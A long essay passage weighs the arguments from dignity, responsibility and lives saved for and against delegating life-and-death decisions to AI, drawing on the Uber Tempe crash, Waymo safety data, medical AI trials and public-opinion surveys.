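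The best reply to Huq holds however accurate machines become. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people should be judged by those who could one day be in their position. Unlike a juror, a program could never be accused of a crime, which explains why even a perfectly accurate robot judge would trouble many people. The argument applies most naturally to punishment, where a community holds one of its own members to account. Triage has no defendant, and the officials who write its rules can satisfy the same ideal because they might need an intensive-care bed themselves.

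People might claim a right to reasons for a decision, to a hearing, or to a human decision-maker, and these are separate claims. An insurer can provide reasons and a hearing without having a human make the initial decision. Its software could state the ground for refusing a treatment, the patient could submit new evidence, and a doctor could then review the case. But if the patient needs treatment before that review could finish, a right to appeal is useless, and a human has to decide before the refusal takes effect. California's SB 1120 takes this approach.

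An unconscious patient can't take part in a hearing, whether a doctor or a program decides. The reasons for the decision therefore have to be set out beforehand, in published criteria that people can debate while they are healthy. Patients on Britain's liver transplant list are already ill, but they wait for months and could use that time to challenge their scores.

The reasons given for a decision must also be the ones that determined it. A language model can produce a fluent justification for almost any output, but the justification may not describe what determined that output. Doctors rationalise too, but a patient's family can question a doctor, who may change her mind. This matters because a hearing is useful only if someone with the power to change the decision is listening.

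Huq is probably right that there is no general right to a human decision. A narrower right, one that applies only when an authority acts against a particular person and that person has time to answer, is easier to defend. It would support bans on automated lethal force and automated refusals of care much better than it would support a ban on automated selection.

### What people think of machines making moral decisions

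In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray report nine studies about driving, law, medicine and war. Participants preferred humans to make the moral decisions in all four fields, and in two of the studies they did so even when the machine's decision turned out well. This preference was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor fully feel, which closely resembles the second premise of the dignity argument. Bigman and Gray then tried three ways to make machines more acceptable: restricting them to advice, describing them as more able to feel, and describing them as more expert. Some of these helped, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

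Later experiments also found aversion, but they suggest different causes. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered about 200 students a free stress assessment, stating the same accuracy whether a doctor or a computer would do it. Forty per cent signed up when it was a doctor and 26 per cent when it was a computer. The researchers attribute the gap to a fear that software will overlook what is unique about a patient.

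Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels (2022) found that people expect algorithms to maximise some measured outcome, and dislike that approach to moral trade-offs. Participants also objected to human employees who had learned to decide that way. A rule that a human must decide would therefore not satisfy people who object to maximising itself. They might prefer a program that respected certain limits to a doctor who followed a formula.

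Surveys show how much the answers depend on the task:

| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, 2020 | Adults in 28 countries | 61% opposed lethal autonomous weapons in war and 21% supported them |
| Pew Research Center, 2022 | 11,004 US adults | 60% would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment advice |
| Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, 2023 | 172 UK adults, recruited online | 69% found AI acceptable for allocating donated livers |
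| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 5,023 US adults | 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% more excited than concerned |

In the Ipsos survey, two-thirds of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill, and 53 per cent cited a lack of accountability. Most opponents therefore gave a reason that would still apply if the machines improved. But opposition also depends on the circumstances. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2016) found in survey experiments that Americans became more supportive of these weapons when the weapons would protect American troops or when other countries were developing them.

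The medical results are also mixed. In Pew's 2022 survey, more people expected AI to reduce doctors' mistakes (40 per cent) than to increase them (27 per cent), but most would be uncomfortable with AI being used in their own care. So at least some of the discomfort is not about accuracy. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* was a small pilot and does not represent the British public, but its participants valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency in a decision-maker more than empathy.

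#### What public aversion can justify

Public aversion matters most to Sparrow's version of the dignity argument, because he holds that convention partly determines what counts as disrespect. If nearly everyone in a society regards death by police robot as degrading, a government that kills people this way is knowingly degrading them. But this justification for a ban lasts only as long as the convention, and conventions about machines may change quickly as people grow used to them. The liver study suggests that no such convention exists for organ allocation, at least in Britain.

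Aversion can also have practical consequences. If potential donors refused to give organs to a scheme run by software, even a more accurate scheme could lead to more deaths. In the liver study, 73 per cent said that the use of AI would not make them less likely to donate. The rest are a large enough minority to affect the supply of organs if people acted on their answers. A legislature can reasonably consider such effects. It may also respect voters' wishes about how public hospitals make decisions, as it does on many other questions, provided that it can reverse the decision later.

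None of this shows that delegation is wrong. A 1958 Gallup poll found that only 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people, and that near-consensus was a prejudice. Strong feelings may reflect a moral insight, but they can also reflect unfamiliarity or a false belief about how a machine works. People who want a permanent international ban therefore have to show which of these explains the feelings they appeal to. They need the strongest case where the ban would deny a better chance of survival to a patient who does not share the aversion.

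## The argument from responsibility

Some people object to delegating life-and-death decisions to machines because they think nobody would answer for the deaths. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation which states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore "never make a management decision". Unlike the objection from dignity, this one depends heavily on the laws and institutions around a machine, which people can change.

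### The premises

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible, because a machine made the choice. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from how people already assign responsibility for simpler products. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because they knew how candles behave. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. In both cases, whoever had control is responsible.

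When a machine learns while it operates, everyone has less control over it. Matthias imagined a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings during use. Such systems learn by trial and error, so even a perfect engineer could not remove all their mistakes.

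Matthias did not propose a ban. He thought that society could no longer do without these machines and would have to find a way of dealing with the gap. Sparrow reached a stricter conclusion about war in *Killer Robots* (2007), arguing that an army may not use a weapon if nobody can justly answer for the people it kills. In civilian life, the argument would run as follows:

1. When a decision leads to someone's death, there must be a person who can fairly answer for it.
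2. People can fairly answer only for what they could foresee and control.
3. Nobody who makes, deploys or uses a learning system can foresee or control its decisions in particular cases.
4. The system itself cannot answer for anything.
5. Therefore, people may not delegate life-and-death decisions to it.

Few people dispute the fourth premise. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that advanced robots might one day have a legal status of their own, so that they could pay for damage they cause. But people would still have to provide the money, and paying would not mean that the program had accepted blame.

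The first premise is too broad. Patients die in surgery without anyone having done wrong, and Matthias himself notes that society shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. The premise is much stronger when the state kills someone. The European Court of Human Rights interprets the European Convention on Human Rights as requiring an investigation that can lead to the identification and punishment of anyone responsible for such a death. If a police robot fired by itself, investigators might find nobody a court could fairly punish.

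The third premise depends on how precisely people must foresee a harm. A hospital cannot know which patient its triage program will misjudge, but it may know from tests that the program misjudges about one in a thousand. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they guarantee nothing in the individual case. Yet someone who throws bricks off a roof is responsible for the injuries without knowing whom the bricks will hit. Many medical programs also stop learning before they go on sale, which makes them easier to test than the lift. Errors that nobody thought to test for, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia program, remain a problem, but they are only a small share of a machine's mistakes.

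### Four kinds of responsibility

People can also mean different things when they demand that someone be responsible. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility. The last column below applies them to a triage program that makes a fatal mistake.

| Kind | What it requires | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
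| Blame | Someone did wrong and has no good excuse | Everyone involved may have a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People can explain their reasons to those affected | The doctor cannot explain a ranking she does not understand |
| Public accountability | Officials justify their conduct to a body that can question and judge them | Only a private supplier knows how the program works, and it keeps this secret |
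| Duty to prevent harm | People know that they must prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | Developers and doctors each assume that the other will catch mistakes |

Only the gap in blame follows directly from the argument's claim that nobody could foresee the machine's choice. The other three can arise even if the program only advises a doctor. They can also arise without AI, since large organisations have long divided work among so many people that nobody answers for the result. An organisation can narrow these gaps without having a person decide each case. For example, NHS Blood and Transplant can publish the formula behind its liver score, justify it to patients and make named staff responsible for finding faults.

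Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a gap in blame gives people less reason to be careful, because they can always excuse themselves, and may make it harder for victims to get compensation. But they deny that a system must be predictable before anyone can be to blame. A manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough is to blame for that decision, even if the crash itself comes as a surprise.

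### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour when it detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact and more than 100 metres away. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software predicted her path without using her earlier movements. According to Fortune (2019), Uber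 had not programmed the system to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, the braking that Uber allowed it to use could no longer prevent one. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking would only soften the impact, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving. Uber relied on Vasquez to step in. She was looking down, and looked back at the road about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

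The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. But the investigators described such inattention as a typical effect of supervising automation, and found that Uber had not done enough to counter it. They blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for this and for the company's poor risk assessment. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

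Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The authorities said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on one phone while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on another. One of them argued that a crash had been inevitable once Uber put her in the car without a second employee. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, on undisclosed terms.

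The crash does not fit Matthias's argument well, because it could have happened without any unpredictable learning by the car. Any driver knows that people cross roads in the wrong place, and Uber's managers could have foreseen that a person monitoring an automated car alone would lose concentration. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber also bears some blame for testing unsafe technology on public roads, as do the Arizona authorities who allowed the tests to attract technology companies. On this view, several parties were responsible for Herzberg's death, but only one was prosecuted.

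### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, even though they had little control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it.

Vasquez is only a partial example. She could have braked at any moment and her main task was to watch the road, so it was fair to hold her partly responsible. But she took the criminal blame for a death made more likely by two decisions she did not make, to disable the emergency braking and to remove the second employee.

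A rule that a person must approve every life-and-death decision can create a moral crumple zone in a hospital. Suppose a doctor approves a program's decisions to discharge forty patients from intensive care in an hour, and one patient dies because the program misjudged him. She had ninety seconds for his case and could not see the program's reasons. Because she signed the file, there seems to be no responsibility gap, and an investigation may end there without examining the managers who set her workload or the company that built the program. Requiring her approval has then hidden the gap and given the hospital less reason to fix what caused the death.

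Matthias also noticed that a qualified person may not be available to check a program's results. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to confirm every result, nobody would need the program. If the law required confirmation, a clinic there would have to stop using the program or have an unqualified person confirm its results.

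Lawmakers can reduce the danger by making managers answerable for the time, information and authority they give reviewers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further for cars by protecting the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way an authorised car drives itself, and making a company answerable to a regulator instead. The government planned to bring the full system into force in 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

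### Is there a gap at all?

Some philosophers deny that machines create a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that there is no gap if responsibility for a machine's act leads back to a person. He also sees no gap if it leads back to nobody, because then nobody was a proper target for blame and the demand for one was illegitimate (summarised in Danaher 2022, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*). This is a useful warning against finding a culprit just because people want one. But whether or not this counts as a gap, a family still lacks something when it asks who will answer for a death and learns that nobody will.

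Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death has nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what he did. Kiener concludes that anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against must answer for it, even if they took every reasonable precaution.

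Suppose an engineer writes software that speeds a car up when fog clears, and the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. The car's owner has fitted tyres that grip badly on wet surfaces. Neither choice alone would cause a crash, but together they do. Kiener holds that the engineer and the owner must each answer for the whole crash.

This is a good reply to the worry about moral accountability, but a weaker one to the worry about blame, since Kiener argues that people can owe an answer without being blameworthy. He also accepts that having so many answerable people is difficult in practice. A grieving family could get fifty apologies, each from someone who made a tiny contribution, and still not learn why the car crashed. An institution such as the NTSB has to put the answers together.

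Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) suggest in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* that people in health care should voluntarily take on some responsibility for harm from AI whose workings nobody can see, even where they are not strictly to blame. Their solution would make such AI permissible. But a volunteer may change their mind after a death, so a law or contract that assigns the responsibility beforehand protects patients better.

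Other philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but consider some of them harmless. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that a bridge can collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and that society tolerates this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI, and that engineers should not settle it alone. They note that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence. This objection supports publicly set safety standards for AI, but it is no reason to think that such standards are impossible or that only a ban would be enough.

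### Liability for the harm

Civil law can settle in advance who must pay compensation for a death, even if nobody deserves blame. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers disputed whether the 1985 directive applied to software. The new one expressly includes software and AI systems, except free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

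The directive also makes it easier to prove a legal claim involving AI. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they assess whether it is defective, and they can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the injury, a court must presume the missing element once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

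But the directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict it. Such defects are close to Matthias's case of an error that nobody could foresee. However, the preamble states that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to reconcile the two.

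Product liability usually does not cover a hospital or police force that uses a sound product badly. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. In certain cases, the directive would have let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims must therefore rely on national law, which often requires them to prove both that the defendant was careless and that this carelessness caused the harm.

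Civil courts can also divide responsibility more finely than the prosecutors did in Tempe. In August 2025, a Miami jury considered a 2019 death involving a Tesla operating on Autopilot. It found the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

Compensation is still a poor substitute for the other kinds of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a rich company may pay and carry on, and that liability does not cover risky conduct that has not yet caused provable harm. Product liability also requires a defect. If a program works as intended and gives the last intensive-care bed to another patient, the family of the patient who dies will probably have no claim.

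### Tragic choices

Danaher argues that a responsibility gap may even be welcome in a case like that of the last bed. He calls a choice tragic if it involves moral claims that nobody can fully satisfy or reconcile. A doctor who saves one patient fails another, and she may suffer lasting guilt or unfair blame even though she had no better option. Handing the choice to a colleague only moves the burden. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but Danaher thinks people benefit from this only if they stop insisting that someone take responsibility for the outcome.

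He limits the proposal to tragic choices and reliable systems, so it does not excuse the crash in Tempe, where a better option plainly existed. He also warns that people who delegate too much may lose their capacity for moral judgement.

One objection is that the managers who delegate the choice remain responsible for delegating it. Danaher replies that delegating a decision can be blameless even if the decision wrongs someone, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide disputed land. Another objection is that organisations will use machines to disguise choices they would rather not defend. A health authority could call a shortage of beds tragic when its own budget cuts had caused it.

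Danaher argues convincingly for relaxing blame, but less convincingly for relaxing the duty to prevent harm. The program behind Britain's liver score made tragic choices, but it also contained a hidden error that disadvantaged cancer patients, and somebody had to be responsible for looking for that error. A hospital can spare its doctors the guilt of choosing between two patients and still require named people to test the program, explain its rules and correct its faults.

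If institutions can assign those duties, the argument from responsibility supports strict conditions on automated selection more than a ban. The same is true of automated refusals of care, where an insurer can be held liable and a doctor can review the decision in time. The argument supports a ban most strongly for police robots that decide to use lethal force, because compensation from a police budget cannot replace punishing a person who killed unlawfully.

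Supporters of a ban would also have to justify any deaths that a safer machine could have prevented. Few patients would accept a higher risk of dying just so that someone could be blamed for their death. Eggert, in *Autonomised harming*, describes how hard it is to weigh a system's potential to reduce harm against the value of rectificatory justice, which means putting right the wrongs done to victims.

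## The argument that a ban would cost lives

If a program misses fewer dangerous illnesses than doctors do, a law that forbids hospitals to rely on it will cost some patients their lives. Opponents of a ban on delegation can turn this into an argument:

1. In some life-and-death tasks, machines make fewer fatal errors than people.
2. Requiring a person to approve each decision may not preserve this advantage, because reviewers add errors of their own.
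3. A ban on delegating those tasks would therefore lead to deaths that delegation would have prevented.
4. Those deaths outweigh whatever the ban would protect.
5. Therefore, it is wrong to ban delegation in those tasks.

Researchers can test the first two premises, but only one task at a time. Evidence that software drives well is no reason to let an insurer's software refuse treatment. Trials cannot settle the fourth premise, because it is a moral claim.

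### A hypothetical hospital

Suppose a hospital has to decide whether to admit or send home each of 10,000 emergency patients. In this hypothetical example, doctors working alone get 300 cases wrong (3 per cent), while a program working alone gets 200 wrong (2 per cent).

If the law forbids the hospital to let the program decide, doctors might review each of the program's recommendations instead. They correct half of its 200 errors, which leaves 100, but they also overrule 2 per cent of its 9,800 correct recommendations, which adds 196. The total is 296 errors, which is 96 more than the program made alone and almost as many as the doctors made without it.

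The table shows how the total changes as the reviewers improve.

| Share of the program's errors that reviewers correct | Errors if they overrule 2% of correct decisions | If they overrule 1% | If they overrule 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 296 | 198 | 149 |
| 80% | 236 | 138 | 89 |
| 100% | 196 | 98 | 49 |

Reviewers who wrongly overrule 2 per cent of correct decisions hardly improve on the program, even if they catch all its errors. Reviewers who correct 80 per cent of the errors and overrule only 0.5 per cent of the correct decisions would reduce the total number of errors to 89. With such reviewers, a law requiring human decisions would prevent errors. But in experiments on human oversight, people reviewing an AI that outperformed them did worse, on average, than the AI alone.

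The total also does not separate fatal errors from others. Suppose half of the program's 200 errors send a seriously ill patient home, and the other half admit someone who is well. If the doctors correct half of each kind, and the only correct decisions they overrule are those to send a patient home, they send home 50 seriously ill patients instead of 100, even though total errors rise to 296. They also make 146 more needless admissions, which could harm other patients if beds are short. So the second premise may not hold for fatal errors even if it holds for the total.

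### Driverless cars

The largest body of evidence for the first premise comes from driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes whether or not its own car was at fault. Its figures imply about three crashes with a death or serious injury, 95 per cent fewer than the roughly 58 that average human drivers would have had. There were also 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused any injury and 93 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

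*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents a separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Companies have had to report even minor scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Its rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

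The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower in this analysis, very close to Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring because the two teams used different methods, although both relied on the company's crash reports and mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS article, also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did.

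These results have several limits. Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not driven far enough to show whether they reduce deaths specifically. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average driving over the same distance would lead to only about three deaths. The comparison leaves out motorways, and the cities have little snow. Human drivers in the benchmark include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo's staff also answer queries from the cars in unusual situations, so the figures are for a system with some human help. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so no one can calculate their crash rates.

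Even with these limits, a reduction of about 80 per cent in injury crashes is hard to explain away. Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation model in which introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument depends on evidence that the first cars are safer than human drivers, which Uber did not have when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

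Driving also differs from the decisions that most supporters of a ban want to keep for people. A car that brakes early or keeps its distance does not choose whom to save, so bans on automated force, refusal and selection would all permit it. Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence against a broad ban that doesn't exempt safety devices, but it is little help in deciding whether a program should assign the last intensive-care bed.

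### Medical AI working alone

A ban on delegation would still let doctors use AI as an assistant, so the medical results most relevant to the argument are those in which software worked without a person.

Heart monitoring shows one of the widest gaps between software and people. Patients with a suspected heart rhythm problem often wear a recorder for days, and technicians search the recording for dangerous episodes. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* compared a program with 167 certified technicians on 14,606 recordings, with panels of cardiologists judging a sample of the episodes. The program missed critical rhythms in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, while the technicians missed them in 44.3. The program also raised more false alarms, with a median of 12 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 5 for the technicians. It would replace the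 technician, but a physician would still receive its report and choose the treatment.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's software on 115,973 old mammograms from the British breast screening service (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). They counted every cancer diagnosed in the following 39 months. The software flagged 54.1 per cent of the women with cancer, compared with 43.7 per cent for the first human reader. It correctly cleared slightly fewer of the healthy women (94.3 against 95.2 per cent). The software did not affect any patient's care, and its designers meant it to replace only one of the two human readers.

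Chest X-rays may be better suited to full automation because many of them are normal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews software that could clear such images without a radiologist. On average, the software cleared about 42 per cent of all images and detected 97.8 per cent of abnormal ones. Radiologists' detection rates in other studies ranged from 53.6 to 95.5 per cent, but those studies used different images, so the comparison is rough.

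Randomised trials of AI that decides alone are rarer. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* describes one by Djinbachian and colleagues (2024), in which software classified bowel growths from camera images. The software did no worse than doctors assisted by AI, but overall accuracy was limited, so matching the doctors did not make it safe enough to rely on.

Automation can also help people whom doctors would not have seen. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes the development of software that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. In a trial with 900 patients, one such program detected 87.2 per cent of cases, and it became the first diagnostic AI that American regulators authorised to work without a clinician's interpretation. In a later trial with young diabetics, the share who completed their eye screening rose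 to 100 per cent when AI did it. The program can prevent blindness rather than death, but similar software for fatal diseases could save lives without being better than a doctor if the patients would otherwise not be examined.

### Medical AI as an assistant

The best randomised evidence in cancer screening comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial in which radiologists with AI found more cancers in fewer readings. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, to check whether screening was missing dangerous cancers.

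There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. This difference could be due to chance, since the result is compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 per cent more. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers and the usual procedure detected 73.8 per cent, while both cleared the same share of healthy women. It will take longer to learn whether screening with AI also reduces deaths.

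In the MASAI trial, a radiologist looked at every woman's images, so a ban on delegating decisions to AI would not remove the benefit. The trial is therefore not evidence that a ban would cause deaths. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

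### Inconsistency and bias in human decisions

Supporters of delegation can fairly insist on comparing machines with real people, who make many mistakes. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German screening programme detected only about 70 per cent of breast cancers between 2011 and 2016, although two people read every mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists to re-examine earlier images from 119 Swiss women whose cancer had appeared between screenings. The images of 37 women showed signs of cancer, though some of these signs were probably much easier to see for someone who knew that cancer had followed.

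Doctors also misjudge whom to test. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer compared emergency doctors' decisions about testing for heart attacks with a program's predictions. The doctors tested many patients at very low risk and failed to test many at high risk, some of whom later had a heart attack or died.

Some human errors vary with the sex or race of the person affected. Greenwood, Carnahan and Huang (2018) studied heart-attack patients in Florida over two decades and found that women were less likely to survive if a male doctor treated them. The study was observational, so differences between the patients of male and female doctors may explain part of the gap.

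Software often learns such biases from human records. In 2019 Obermeyer and three colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict medical costs as a substitute for need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A biased program can do great harm, but researchers were able to find the fault in this one and measure what a correction would do, which is not easy with thousands of doctors.

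### Replies to the argument

#### Good test results may not carry over

Kelly and colleagues ran Google's software at twelve London screening sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, and found that the threshold they had set using images from 2016 no longer worked well. In 2023 the software flagged 11 to 12 per cent of women for further tests, while the first human readers recalled 4 to 5 per cent. The researchers reset the threshold after about two weeks, and the software's recall rate fell to 6.7 per cent at one service and 10 per cent at the other. It still ranked images by risk as well as before, so the fault was in its calibration rather than its ability to read images. A hospital that had let the software decide from the first day would have alarmed hundreds of healthy women.

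Accurate software also doesn't necessarily benefit patients. Sullivan (2026) argues in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* that researchers should compare whole courses of care, including whether patients who test positive get treatment. For example, software that looks only for diabetic eye damage may miss a swollen optic nerve that a doctor would notice.

This reply means that a good laboratory score is not enough to show that a ban would cost lives. It does not refute the argument for machines that already work in ordinary use, such as Waymo's cars.

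#### One fault can repeat everywhere

Sullivan also warns that autonomous systems can repeat an error across many cases. Doctors have different blind spots, so a second opinion may save a patient whom one doctor misjudges. If every hospital uses the same program, the second opinion will be the same as the first. A program could therefore have the same average error rate as a group of doctors but a much greater risk of disaster.

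Driverless cars have shown the same weakness. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal and endangers children. The recall also illustrates the counterargument that a company can correct every car with one update, much faster than a government could retrain every driver. Doctors sometimes share a fatal mistake too. In the 1980s they commonly gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, until a trial showed that two of the drugs increased deaths.

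Whether a shared fault is worse than scattered ones depends on how quickly someone notices it. Road crashes are visible, and companies must report them. But a patient wrongly sent home may die weeks later without anyone connecting the death to a program. The fault in Britain's liver score disadvantaged cancer patients for years. Hospitals could limit this risk by using several independently developed programs and introducing each update at a few sites first.

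#### The people who gain and lose are different

A machine that makes fewer errors than people still makes some that people would not. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with AI, this arrangement found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed. It also missed 40 that they had found, 35 of them high-risk. Most people would accept that trade-off if they could not know which group they would be in.

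The exchange is harder to justify if the people who lose by it belong to an identifiable group. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tested software that looks for dangerous symptoms in messages from patients on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes. It found a performance gap for this population that developers would have to close before the software could work without doctors. A cautious design that passed alerts to clinicians flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages, so clinicians would still have most of the work.

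If a program does better than doctors for some groups of patients but worse for others, a hospital could still benefit by letting it decide only for the groups in which it does better. For example, a hospital could have used the 1990s pneumonia program only for patients without asthma. But the hospital has to identify the groups beforehand, and rare conditions may provide too few cases to test.

#### Lives saved do not answer an objection of principle

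People who regard a human decision as a right can accept every number in the hypothetical hospital example and still support a ban. Rights often limit what a government may do to save lives. A law that made every healthy adult donate a kidney would save many patients, but hardly anyone would vote for it. The fourth premise is therefore false as a general rule, and defenders of delegation have to show that the lives saved outweigh the right to a human decision.

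A more accurate test helps the patient who chooses it, unlike compulsory donation, which takes something from one person to save another. The case for delegation is therefore good for such tests, weaker for triage, and weakest for police robots.

If one in twenty errors in the hypothetical hospital were fatal, doctors working alone would cause five more deaths per 10,000 patients than the program. Supporters of a ban can consistently accept those deaths for the sake of a principle, but they should say so and not assume that human review would prevent them.

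### May machines take lives to save lives?

A machine can save lives by making fewer mistakes, or by deliberately sacrificing one person to save others. The argument so far does not require deliberate sacrifice. In two online experiments with 316 people in total, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, 2015) found that participants expected robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person for several, and blamed robots more for failing to do so.

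In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle changed the story to make the killing more deliberate. They asked 199 people to imagine four miners on a train without brakes. A repairman, or an advanced repair robot, can divert the train onto a side track, where hitting a lone miner will slow it enough to save the four. The lone miner's death is the means of saving them rather than a side effect.

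About 36 per cent of participants thought it wrong to divert the train, and 16 per cent thought it wrong not to. Neither these figures nor the blame participants assigned differed significantly between the man and the robot. In one of the earlier experiments, 49 per cent had condemned the human for diverting the train, but only 13 per cent had condemned the robot. Scheutz and Malle suggest that people apply the same standard to both when the killing is a means to an end. But they caution that the earlier story was ambiguous and that the new one put more emphasis on saving lives.

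In the published version of the chapter, Malle and Scheutz (2021) summarise the wider research differently. People apply the same norms to humans and machines when asked what either should do, but judge them differently after the decision. They can imagine how the decision felt to a human, which lets them justify it in a way they do not for a machine. Malle and Scheutz conclude that machines will have to explain their decisions if people are to accept them.

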